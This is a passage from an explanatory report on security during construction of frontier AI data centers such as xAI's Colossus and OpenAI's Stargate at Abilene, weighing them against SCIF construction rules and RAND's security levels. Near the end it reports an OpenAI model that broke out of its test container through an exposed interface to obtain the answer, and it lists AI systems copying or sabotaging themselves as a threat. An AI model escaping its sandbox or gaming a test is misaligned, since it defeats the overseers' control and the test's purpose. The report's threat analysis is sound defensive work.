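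A vacant appliance plant has some counterintelligence advantages. Like materials bought at random for a SCIF abroad, it is hard to target in advance, because no one in earlier years could have expected it to hold a frontier AI cluster. The short schedule also left a foreign service little time to place someone on the crew. But xAI inherited ducts, conduits and wiring that strangers had installed, and it had little time to trace them while rushing to finish by September. The rules for SCIFs abroad call for stripping out uncontrolled space completely, which would have defeated the purpose of leasing a finished factory.

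### Colossus 2

xAI used much the same method for its next site in Memphis. Ontiveros and colleagues date the start to March 7, 2025, when the company bought a warehouse of about a million square feet. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows data centers through satellite images, drone footage and filings, puts the first land clearing beside the building at February 28. The first cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, came online around October 19, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

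That is almost eight months, nearly twice as long as the first Colossus took, though for a cluster with more than twice the computing power. Ontiveros and colleagues make a comparison more favorable to xAI, counting about 200 megawatts of cooling installed in six months, against 15 months for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI at Abilene. But cooling is only one part of a data center, and xAI again started with an existing building, while the Abilene contractors had to build on an open field.

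xAI set up gas turbines to power the site just over the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks it may have done this to get faster approval. By mid-June 2026 the site could support an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, and the roof of a third building was half finished. Epoch AI expects capacity to reach about 1.5 gigawatts early in 2027.

The size of the construction workforce is hard to establish because the job figures from xAI and the utility don't describe it. xAI promises Memphis "hundreds of permanent jobs" and says it hires local contractors. The utility mentioned 300 jobs in 2024 but did not make clear whether they were permanent.

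### Stargate at Abilene

Far more is public about the companies building the Abilene campus. Crusoe, a data center developer that first planned a cryptocurrency mine on the land, is building eight data centers there for Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. DPR Construction manages the schedule and logistics, and the electrical and mechanical contractors, Rosendin Electric and Southland Brandt, hold separate contracts.

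Planning began in March 2024, when about 25 architects, engineers and contractors met at Crusoe's office in San Francisco, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. Crews were clearing land for the first two buildings by the end of May. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that Building 1 became fully operational around September 26, 2025, sixteen months later.

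Sources disagree about when Building 2 was ready. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that both buildings were operating in September 2025. Epoch AI saw trucks and construction equipment still beside Building 2 in a satellite image from that month, and dates its completion to late December.

Work on six more buildings started in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported a target of mid-2026 for the whole campus, but the builders missed it. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the customer had received six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Oracle gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that they were operating by November 1, but it assumed that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had.

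These estimates have changed. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as probably operational. Later that month, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were running, about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's site timeline now shows Buildings 3 and 4 starting operation in late May.

According to ENR's article, the contractors delivered each 474,000-square-foot building in under a year, and each data hall in roughly ten months "from start to energizing". These figures end when the power comes on, whereas the sixteen months for Building 1 also include clearing the land beforehand and installing tens of thousands of chips afterward. The contractors' pace is still remarkable for a building of that size, and they have described in some detail how they managed it.

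### Where the time went

DPR's design called for four nearly identical halls per building. John Arcello, who led the project for DPR, told ENR that "if you take 20 steps, you've seen the entire data hall". Designers limited the wall panels to four types, and workers at an off-site plant made them in under 40 days. Each of the first two buildings needed 672 panels. Crews hung 15 to 20 a day and enclosed each building in less than eight weeks. Rosendin reduced its underground electrical racks to two styles, and other suppliers sent equipment on prebuilt skids.

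Structural engineers completed their detailed models in under six weeks, and fabricated steel reached the site within three months. Several crews worked at once and "hopscotched" each other. When one crew finished its part of hall A, it moved to hall C, while the crew from hall B moved to hall D. After an equipment change threatened a 154-day delay, 84 office staff from several firms reworked the schedule and cut the delay to 28 days.

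The existing substation could supply 200 megawatts, too little for eight buildings, so Crusoe added a gas-fired plant of about 340 megawatts. Within weeks the team was designing it and buying turbines.

The site had 2,785 workers in late July 2025, and the first two buildings had taken about 2.75 million hours of labor by May, or some 1,400 years of full-time work. DPR managed 60 subcontractors, and the other main contractors had about 30 more. Rosendin drew electricians from "California to Maine" and had assigned 180 supervisors. ENR reported an expected peak of nearly 5,000 workers, but according to w.media, Crusoe later thanked the 7,000 who came to the site every day.

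Several of these techniques affect security during construction, some for better and some for worse. Prefabrication moves work out of sight of anyone guarding the gate, a weakness the Soviets exploited in Moscow. At Abilene, though, DPR's own crews made the panels, so a security manager would have had one plant to watch instead of dozens of suppliers. Repetition helps inspectors, because an extra cable tray or box stands out when every hall is supposed to look the same.

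Overlapping crews make a site harder to secure. An inspector needs time between one trade and the next to look inside a wall before crews close it, and hopscotching is meant to eliminate that time. With four halls at different stages, several walls may be ready to close on the same afternoon. The builder could still inspect every wall, but would need to hire more inspectors or let inspectors stop a crew that another crew is waiting for.

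Phased building can also put construction workers near model weights, which are usually not on site early in a project. At Abilene, Building 1 was running OpenAI's work in September 2025 while thousands of people were still building the halls beside it, and they remained there for at least another year. Colossus 2 has grown in the same way. Security staff at these campuses have to protect a live AI cluster and a building site at the same time, which is closer to renovating part of a working SCIF than to building a new one.

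### The later Stargate campuses

Six other US sites are at much earlier stages. The table lists their planned total power, including cooling, and their latest reported status. Most of the information comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, updated with later news where available.

| Site | Developer | Work began | Planned power | Latest reported state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Q3 2025 | 2.0 GW | No computing online in July 2026; first building due late 2026 |
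| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Q4 2025 | 2.2 GW | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Q3 2025 | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing in March 2026; first building due by October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Q1 2026 | 1.3 GW | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Q4 2025 | 1.4 GW | First of three buildings reportedly almost complete in June 2026 |
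| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Q4 2025 | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

The July update on Shackelford County is from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Epoch AI expects construction of the five larger campuses to finish around the end of 2028. Together with Abilene and Lordstown, they would bring Stargate to more than 9 gigawatts.

The Michigan building that ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI начали строительство кампуса The Barn* called "almost complete" by June was probably a finished shell without its electrical and cooling equipment. Satellite images from March 2026 showed foundation work, and steel went up late that month.

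That campus has an unusual labor arrangement, with about 700 union tradespeople working under a project labor agreement that sets employment terms for the whole job, according to Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*. The builders expect to create more than 2,500 union jobs over the life of the project. Security screening would have to be added separately, but the agreement may make it easier because the union already knows the workers it sends.

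If each of the five larger campuses needed a crew the size of Abilene's at its peak, Stargate would employ roughly 25,000 to 35,000 more construction workers. The crews would not all peak in the same month, but any plan to vet the trades would still have to allow for numbers of that order, spread over four states and several developers, with electricians moving from one job to the next.

### What the public record says about security

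The table below compares the main steps of ICD 705 practice with the public evidence. "Documented" means a first-hand or independent account describes the practice. "Claimed" means the company or a partner has asserted it. "Contradicted" means there is evidence of the opposite, and "unknown" means public accounts do not settle whether the practice was followed.

| ICD 705 practice | Colossus and Colossus 2 | Stargate, mainly Abilene |
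| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting of trades | Unknown | Unknown; ENR documents about 90 subcontractors and nationwide recruiting, but no screening |
| Site access | Unknown during construction; a supplier-sponsored video tour documents outsiders inside later | Unknown |
| Control of materials | Unknown | Unknown as a security measure; documented that DPR's own crews made the wall panels |
| Inspection before closing walls | Unknown | Unknown |
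| Signal shielding | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent accreditation | Unknown, and unlikely without a government sponsor | Unknown, and unlikely without a government sponsor |
| Protecting drawings and site details | Claimed: the Memphis chamber withheld the address on security grounds, but it soon became public | Contradicted in part: a public air-permit application includes blueprints |
| Approving the final design before construction | Unknown | Contradicted for the buildings as a whole |

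The last row shows the clearest departure from the government's method. At Abilene the builders ordered steel based on early designs, and six months into the job Crusoe expanded the project from two buildings to eight. Contractors could have held back one sensitive room until someone approved its final drawings, but there is no sign of this in ENR's account. Commercial builders routinely work this way, which is a large part of why they are fast.

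Epoch AI lists the air-permit application among its sources for Abilene and identifies the page with the blueprints. Air-permit drawings are meant to show regulators where the exhaust comes from and may reveal nothing about locks or cable routes, but NPSA's advice about planning portals still applies to such files. Texas building filings also give the expected completion dates of individual halls.

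Anyone with satellite images can follow the construction. Epoch AI's analysts count the chillers on the roofs and pads, check whether substations look finished, and note whether the vehicles beside a building are construction trucks or parked cars. From this they can estimate to within a month or two when a hall will start running. A foreign intelligence service with better satellites could do at least as well, and could use the estimate to time an approach to a technician for the weeks when chips arrive.

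Musk's company was more secretive at the start. Officials from the Memphis utility signed nondisclosure agreements, and at the June 2024 press conference the chamber's president declined to identify the site because of "global security concerns". City council members complained that they had heard about the project the night before or on the day. This secrecy ended once the project was public, unlike the kind that protects a SCIF. Supermicro, the server maker, later paid for a filmed tour of the finished cluster, which Kennedy describes in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. The tour is weak evidence of poor access control, because a company can check what a film crew records, but accredited SCIFs do not usually appear in suppliers' marketing videos.

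Google and Microsoft have long published general accounts of the fences, guards, identity checks and entry logs at their data centers, and OpenAI called in May 2024 for new work on the physical security of AI data centers. These accounts deal mostly with buildings in use. Microsoft's, for example, describe how a visitor gets into a working data hall, but not who watched the electricians when Crusoe's subcontractors wired its data halls next to OpenAI's.

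### How much the silence means

Companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Publishing a search routine helps people get around it, and saying that workers undergo background checks invites questions about those who failed. So the many "unknown" entries are only weak evidence that the measures are missing.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a developer screens its building crews, and a 10 percent chance that it would say so publicly if it did. If the developer says nothing, the estimated chance that it screens them falls to about 47 percent. If the chance of a public statement were 50 percent instead, silence would lower the estimate to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but the first case seems closer to the truth for guards, searches and staff vetting.

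ENR's account of Abilene is somewhat better evidence than a press release because the contractors talked at length about what slowed them down, including power, equipment swaps, water for flushing pipes and finding enough supervisors. They did not mention escorts for uncleared workers or mandatory stops before closing walls, which would have affected the schedule of a site with thousands of people and might well have come up. Badges and ordinary background checks would not have affected the schedule, so they could have been in place without being mentioned. The site probably had some conventional security and nothing close to the overseas SCIF regime, though this is an inference from what the contractors chose to discuss.

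Thiergart argued in 2025 that AI companies might not copy government personnel rules because the labs depend on many engineers who are not US citizens, US clearances take too long, and strict compartments would slow research too much. These objections apply to research staff but are much weaker for building crews, because the domestic SCIF rules do not require clearances for construction workers, and an electrician can work almost as well without knowing what a hall is for.

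### Hiring from the intelligence services

Security recruitment is harder to hide than guards because companies have to advertise jobs. *Help wanted*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported in November 2026 that AI firms were hiring former spies and counterintelligence officers, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Revelio Labs, which tracks job postings, called counterintelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI firms.

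OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. It has since advertised for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills. Anthropic named David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA, to the national security advisory council it launched in August 2025. In an advertisement for a threat-intelligence engineer, Anthropic describes itself as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state attackers.

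The companies clearly take espionage seriously, but their job advertisements are less informative about construction, since the advertised roles concern hackers, employees and executives. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has been recruiting an intelligence officer in Taiwan, where its largest customer operates, to look for espionage, sabotage and terrorism by insiders. An AI company worried about its building sites could post a similar officer to Abilene. It might also hire one through a contractor, in which case no advertisement would carry its name.

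Finding such people may be difficult. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Former ASML security chief Aernout Reijmer said that security chiefs are preoccupied with AI-driven hacking, which can leave little attention for protecting executives from traditional spying. Construction sites probably get even less attention, since the people who work on them are not the company's own staff.

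These recruits are there to deal with cases like one at OpenAI, which fired an engineer in October 2026 after finding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged the engineer with illegally intercepting communications, and the engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6. Inspecting the walls during construction would not have caught a device placed behind a television years later. Regular searches for bugs, which ICD 705 also covers, might have caught it.

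### Sharing a building, or a fence

It is harder to decide who should check a building when several companies use it. Sara Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI tools for the government, discuss colocation in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Lawfare, September 10, 2026). In colocation, many customers lease racks in one facility. They write that such facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but hold only about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American lab could be training a model inches away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws.

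Shah and Feldman worry mainly about sites abroad, where space is scarce and American regulators have little reach. Vacancies have been close to zero for three years, so tenants have little choice, and landlords seldom say who else is on the floor. Shah and Feldman want the federal government to set baseline standards for data centers with sensitive AI projects, covering access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. They also want AI companies to find out who the other tenants are. By their account, two earlier federal efforts, on identifying cloud customers and on where companies may store model weights, have effectively ended. They add that in early 2026 the administration shelved a draft rule against Chinese equipment in US data centers.

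Colossus and Stargate campuses each serve one customer or a few very large ones, so they are not colocation in this sense, and there is no sign of a Chinese tenant at either. The article gives no case of a spy stealing weights through a neighboring rack and no count of the frontier models run in shared halls. The risk it describes is plausible but more pressing for smaller AI companies renting overseas than for OpenAI in Texas.

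American rivals, however, now share sites. SpaceX rents capacity at Colossus to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, for about $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs to May 2029, according to The Decoder. Anthropic is also expanding into Colossus 2, which the coding company Cursor uses too. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped plans to expand in early 2026, and Microsoft took over the land next door. Crusoe is now building two data centers and a 900-megawatt power plant there for Microsoft, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Epoch AI expects the expansion to reach 672 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2027 (*Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, 2026). Construction crews will therefore work beside OpenAI's running clusters for at least another year.

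SCIF planners consider the neighbors when deciding where to build. A tenant at a commercial campus gets whichever neighbors the developer signs up, sometimes after the tenant has moved in. Microsoft still owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so it is hardly an enemy, and neither Microsoft nor xAI has a foreign state's reasons to steal weights. But each additional company brings its own contractors, deliveries and visitors, and nobody outside knows whether one person on the campus has authority over all of them, as a site security manager would.

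A company that rents a finished building also cannot supervise its construction. xAI fitted out the first Colossus in 122 days in 2024, before Anthropic became a customer. Anthropic can ask who worked on the walls and the power system, and can have specialists search the parts they can reach. For anything else, it depends on whatever records xAI kept during the work.

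## Whether frontier AI compute needs classified-grade construction

Nothing public shows that the builders of Colossus or the Stargate campuses followed anything close to ICD 705. The argument that they should have is roughly that a hostile state wants what the buildings will hold, and an ordinary commercial site would not keep a determined state out. The argument also holds that the companies will not spend enough to change that, and that by the time they are willing to, it will be too late to open the walls. Someone can accept most of this and still think the money should go to something other than careful construction.

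### From Aschenbrenner's essay to the Gladstone study

While a researcher at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In June 2024 he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris summarize in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Aschenbrenner argued that AI capabilities had grown so steadily with computing power that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, might arrive before 2030. He expected a shocking demonstration or an accident to make the national security agencies take AI seriously. After that, he thought, the president would consider ideas that sounded outrageous in 2024, from locking down the labs to nationalizing them.

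The essay's forecast date mattered most to the debate about buildings. If Aschenbrenner is right, the halls now under construction may house the most valuable technology in the world, but if that technology arrives twenty years later than he forecast, most of them will be obsolete by then. His forecast is not evidence of how easily a spy could get into one.

The Harris brothers examined this question in a 12-month study of what a government-backed superintelligence project would need. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, and took no position on whether to start such a project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at AI labs, and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024, they and a team of former special forces and intelligence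 personnel toured a data center that houses a giant cloud company's AI clusters.

The visitors asked who had made the fire alarms and which company had built the facility. One of them, who had run similar operations in the field, estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The Harrises asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They write that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They also write that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

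The brothers told TIME about two incidents they had learned of from national security officials and data center operators. In one, attackers hit an AI data center belonging to a top US technology company and stole intellectual property. In the other, someone attacked a specific component at a similar site. If that attack had succeeded, it would have taken the whole facility offline for months. The Harrises said that even the most advanced sites then under construction, including Stargate, were probably vulnerable in the same ways.

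### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Harrises do not name the site or its owner. They blacked out the component and the method, and randomized the length of each redaction to keep readers from guessing the missing words. They explain in *America's Superintelligence Project* that their sources asked them to withhold the details because the weakness is serious and cheap to exploit. That is a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on the brothers' judgment and on mostly anonymous witnesses. The brothers say that an unredacted version circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

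The operator said the $20,000 estimate assumes the attacker already has all the necessary parts, so it may leave out the hardest thing to buy, and it probably leaves out the months of planning too. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers tell what sounds like the same story about a $10 billion facility. The transcript puts the cost of the attack at $30, presumably a slip for $30,000. Even the highest of these figures is far below the value of the site, so the conclusion still holds. But the figures are estimates and shouldn't be quoted as measurements, since nobody carried out the attack.

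The incidents are weaker evidence than the site visit. Neither appears in the public text of the study, and the account in TIME omits the company, the date, the attacker and how the thieves got in. If they used a stolen password, the theft has no bearing on construction. The attempted sabotage is more relevant because it suggests that somebody outside the study had already noticed that one component could disable a whole site.

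The Harrises also make a larger claim, that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. They report that lab insiders told them, during an earlier investigation, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both could be true, because victims can keep quiet. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that companies rarely report physical intrusions at data centers because nothing obliges them to. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. Still, the claim of regular theft rests on a few unnamed people. The sabotage finding deserves more trust, because experienced operators examined the equipment and the site's security chief agreed about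 the consequences.

### Who bears the loss

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of IAPS drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They argue that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because part of the cost of a breach falls on national security and on competitors. These experts are well qualified to explain how attacks work, but the claim about underinvestment depends more on the economic reasoning, which doesn't show how large the shortfall would be.

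Suppose a security measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the measure saves it $25 million on average, so a sensible developer will not buy it. If the same theft would cost society as a whole $5 billion, the measure is worth $250 million. These figures are invented, but the underinvestment argument rests entirely on this difference between the developer's loss and society's.

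The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued to the government that American AI developers take the risks seriously but are competing with each other, so a company that spent enough to keep out the best Chinese hacking groups would risk falling behind (IFP 2025).

The argument fits quiet theft well, because a developer whose weights have leaked can still sell the model, while the damage falls on rivals and the country. It fits sabotage less well, because the owner of a wrecked cooling plant bears most of the loss. In the Harrises' own example of a $2 billion site, half a year of idleness would waste about $200 million if the site wears out over five years. A $300,000 fix would then be worth buying even if the chance of such an attack over the site's life were only 0.15 percent.

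If the Harrises are right, the operator passed up very cheap protection, most likely because it didn't know about the problem. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they offer some support for this, writing that data center security requirements usually come from customer contracts rather than from a common set of best practices. They also want the government to brief labs regularly on threats and to involve people with experience of sabotage in designing new sites. Either measure would probably do more to protect against the $20,000 attack than a SCIF wall would.

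### Fixing a finished building

Edouard Harris told TIME that the country could end up with dozens of data centers that are "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the required level of security. Harris and his brother know of several teams, which they do not name, studying whether an existing site could reach that level. The teams' preliminary answer is no. An expert who works with frontier labs told the brothers that implementing SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years, and that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities.

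The clearest example is leaving a few feet of empty space between the racks and the walls of the hall, which makes it much harder for someone on the other side to pick up stray signals. At the design stage, the gap only takes up some floor area. If the owner decides on it later, the hall will be too small, and Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that the owner would then have to knock down and redesign the facility. Harris and his brother call such choices "one-way doors" and advise companies to look for the cheap ones first.

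But much of what they found wrong can be fixed. Owners can add the defenses against the cheap attack to a working site. WilmerHale advises owners who are already building to protect or relocate exposed cooling, power and generator equipment, and to put power, cooling and building controls on separate networks. Signal leaks may also be easier to fix than the Harrises assume. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes adding protection to existing sites. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, wants inspectors to be able to verify international agreements at data centers whose owners they do not trust. If the defenses work there, they could also help an owner keep listeners out.

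The Harrises themselves say that if the government recognizes the danger late, it will have to retrofit key facilities urgently. So the claim that facilities "can't be retrofitted" is too strong in general. It holds best for the layout of the halls, continuous shielding, and anything a crew has already sealed into the structure.

The designers of the five larger Stargate campuses that followed Abilene had time to act on the warning, because work on them began months after the Harrises published. The campuses are expected to be finished close to the 2028 or 2029 target in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft. The designers could have left the extra few feet at little cost, but no public source shows whether they did.

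It is also unclear what a fully secure site would look like. One former cyber operator told the Harrises that he knew of no ultra-secure project of this size. The Harrises suggest starting with a single chip, or a group of eight with a simulated network, having professional attackers try to break into it, and scaling up the designs that withstand the attacks. They expect some of these prototypes to fail, which is hard to reconcile with their advice that the country may need to break ground on a secure gigawatt-scale site within months.

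### The case against, and the replies

A spy who wants model weights has easier routes than a building site. The Harrises' own evidence includes a former OpenAI researcher's account of two software weaknesses that, used together, would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. The researcher said the problems went unaddressed for months, while OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated. In the same article, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. Insiders are another easy route, and a state that can recruit an engineer has little reason to place someone on the construction crew. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider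 breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders.

The usual argument for starting on physical security early is that attackers move to the easiest route still open, and a company can repair software much faster than a building. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities takes years, so a company that ignores its buildings until its network is secure will start years late. The argument is fair, but it justifies only the measures that a company must take early, including generous spacing, good records of who did the work, and inspections before the drywall goes up. It doesn't justify every expensive feature of a SCIF while the network is still the weak point.

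Encryption inside the chips could make the building matter less. If the weights were readable only inside a protected part of the processor, a listening device in the wall would collect nothing of use. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes work on dedicated hardware to enforce this kind of protection, which could sharply reduce the number of places where an attacker might get at the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a whole design, with sealed compartments, devices that let data travel only one way, and mathematical proofs that the links between compartments behave as intended. According to the report, operators could start building such centers today with proven technology.

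However, RAND's design is for running finished models, and it requires fixed software and limited outside connections. It is poorly suited to training new models, because the software changes constantly during that work. It also requires restricted physical access, so someone still has to trust the building. The hardware in *AI Security Priorities* is a research goal, intended partly for places where the protected areas in current chips are not secure enough. Chip encryption also can't protect a cooling plant. Hardware protections would most likely help by shrinking the part of a campus that needs classified-grade construction, possibly to a few rooms.

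Weights also lose value quickly. Few states would now go to much trouble to steal the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a developer replaces its best model long before the data center needs major repairs. Spending years securing a building is hard to justify when the weights it protects will be out of date within a year.

Each model's weights have a short useful life, but the same building houses one model after another. A device hidden in a wall in 2026 might still be there for the models of 2030, and a patient intelligence service could leave it dormant until there was something worth stealing. The Harrises describe a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, then steals the model and sabotages the lab. The short life of weights is a better argument against worrying about compromised servers, because operators usually replace servers within a few years.

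Secure government systems suffer breaches too, as IAPS concedes alongside its argument about underinvestment. It adds that state-backed Chinese hackers have gone undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that an AI company would do better than agencies with decades of practice.

Known breaches are a poor guide to whether construction security precautions work, because we don't hear how many attempts failed. Most of the known cases are also network intrusions, which show little about physical construction. *America's Superintelligence Project* accepts that no site will be impenetrable and sets a lower bar. It argues that attacks should be difficult enough that the United States can tell who carried them out and can credibly threaten to retaliate. Sign-in records and lists of workers would help trace an attack even if a spy got through.

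The objection that probably matters most to the companies is that delay could make the country lose its lead. The Harrises share this concern and write that falling behind China is just as bad whether the cause is theft or security rules that burden researchers. But they also write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the labs are secured.

Some rough algebra helps here. Let L be the lead in months, p the chance that a rival steals the model without the extra security, and q the chance with it. Assume that a theft wipes out the lead completely. Security that causes a delay of d months then increases the expected lead only if

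d < L(p − q) / (1 − q)

With a six-month lead, security that halves the chance of theft from 50 to 25 percent is worth up to two months of delay. If careful construction alone only lowered the chance from 50 to 45 percent, because spies could still get in through the network, it would be worth just over two weeks. The Harrises in effect argue that the chance of theft without added security is close to 1, in which case almost any delay is acceptable so long as the security works. Their evidence is the same set of anonymous statements about penetrated labs. The calculation also leaves out sabotage, and including it would justify more delay.

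Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the Harris brothers for The Cognitive Revolution, objects to the race itself. He read their study as a warning, and sees the number of weaknesses to fix, the damage to American values and the concentration of power as reasons to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China. The Harrises answer that no deal is possible until each side can verify what the other is doing, and that the hardware to do so does not exist. Even if Labenz is right about the project, companies will keep building large clusters and will still not want them bugged.

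Finally, vetting construction workers does not protect a data center from drones. The Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged three Amazon facilities, two by direct hits and one by a strike nearby, according to WilmerHale. American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers.

Supporters of construction security have to concede that vetting and inspection would not stop an open strike. They can reply that such a strike is an act of war that invites retaliation, so a state at peace with the United States is more likely to prefer a deniable attack. Ordinary design choices, such as where to put the chillers, also affect how much damage a strike would do. American Security Project recommends duplicate systems and standby sites in other regions. But the Harrises' intelligence sources thought that splitting a superintelligence cluster between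 distant campuses would make the links between them too vulnerable. Using several sites may therefore suit the government services that American Security Project has in mind better than it suits training a frontier model.

The Harrises also argue that destroying a developer's secure site can make its weights easier to steal, because the developer must then either stop work or move it somewhere less secure. They acknowledge that this holds only for a developer in a race, since one that could wait would store its weights safely and rebuild.

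### Sorting the threats

The right precautions depend on which attacks an owner is worried about. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the relevant parts of ICD 705 depend on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research methods, and AI systems acting on their own. The table sorts the main threats by how much an owner can do about them between site selection and handover. In the table, "only" means "only in practice", since an owner with unlimited money could always demolish the building.

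| Threat | What construction-phase measures can do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices or openings sealed into walls, floors or ducts | Only they can stop it | Later searches can miss things, and the Moscow embassy could not be cleared without wrecking it |
| Drawings copied during design and building | Only they can stop it | The owner cannot get the information back |
| Racks placed too close to an outer or public wall | Only they can stop it | Moving the walls means rebuilding the hall |
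| Altered power, cooling or server equipment | Help | Tampering may happen at the factory, and replacement parts keep arriving |
| Signals leaking from equipment | Help | Shielding and distance work alongside defenses in the chips and software |
| Cheap sabotage of exposed equipment | Help | Good placement is easiest at the start, but barriers can come later |
| Remote access that contractors leave behind | Help | The operator can also find and close it after handover |
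| Network intrusion, stolen passwords, tainted software or training data | No effect | The attacker never needs the building |
| Staff who pass on research methods | No effect | The secret is in someone's head |
| Drone and missile strikes | No effect from vetting or inspection | The attacker needs no access to the site |
| An AI system that copies or sabotages itself | Almost no effect | It already has legitimate access |

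Few threats can be stopped only by measures taken during construction, and none of these has been publicly confirmed at an AI data center. Most of the precautions against them are fairly ordinary, such as inspecting walls before crews close them, restricting drawings and leaving space around the racks. Leaving space is strictly a design choice, but it must also be settled before the building is finished.

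Equipment is the hardest case in the middle of the table. The Harrises argue that screening hardware on arrival is not enough against a country that controls much of the supply chain, and they quote a former intelligence official who thought the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to installation. No data center builder can do that. They especially worry about the small controllers that manage server boards, because these controllers keep running when the server is off and can read its firmware. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them. Careful receiving and storage at the building site would catch only equipment swapped in transit.

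The AI system itself is the least familiar threat. Thiergart argues that operators should treat models as a new type of insider threat, one that may act with more autonomy than existing insider programs were designed for. The Harrises describe an OpenAI model that, during a test, found an exposed interface on the machine hosting the test and used it to break out of its container and obtain the answer. Wall construction would not have prevented this. Sealed compartments and one-way links like those in RAND's design are a more direct defense, and some of them need their own rooms and cable routes, which an architect has to plan for.

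## The construction standards proposed for AI data centers

The most detailed proposal for building an AI data center that could withstand a hostile state is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, that the nonprofit SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. It takes its security level from RAND and its wall specifications from ICD 705. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, published its own draft in July 2026, but that draft does not cover the building. Private developers are not required to follow either document.

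### RAND's list of measures

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels and listed the measures a company would need at each. The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also needs everything from the levels below. The table gives the measures that concern the site and its equipment, and the number of independent layers of defense RAND expects.

| Level | Guards and access | Devices, signals and suppliers | Independent layers |
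| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2 | Office security; careful disposal of printed papers | Review of suppliers' security | Not specified |
| SL3 | Data centers guarded or locked at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; testers who try to break in | Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices; a monitored supply chain, down to the air conditioners | 2 |
| SL4 | More guards and electronic monitoring; a log of all access; no personal devices near the weights | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks | 4 |
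| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters; heavier guarding again | Rigorous device inspections; advanced defenses against side channels; hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | 8 |

Nearly all of these rules apply to a building already in operation. They don't cover who may work on the construction site or when an inspector should look inside a wall. The sweeps for devices come closest to a construction rule, but they happen after the walls close and can miss a dormant device. SL5 covers construction indirectly, because RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence material. US agencies keep such material in SCIFs, so a company that took this requirement literally would have to follow all of ICD 705.

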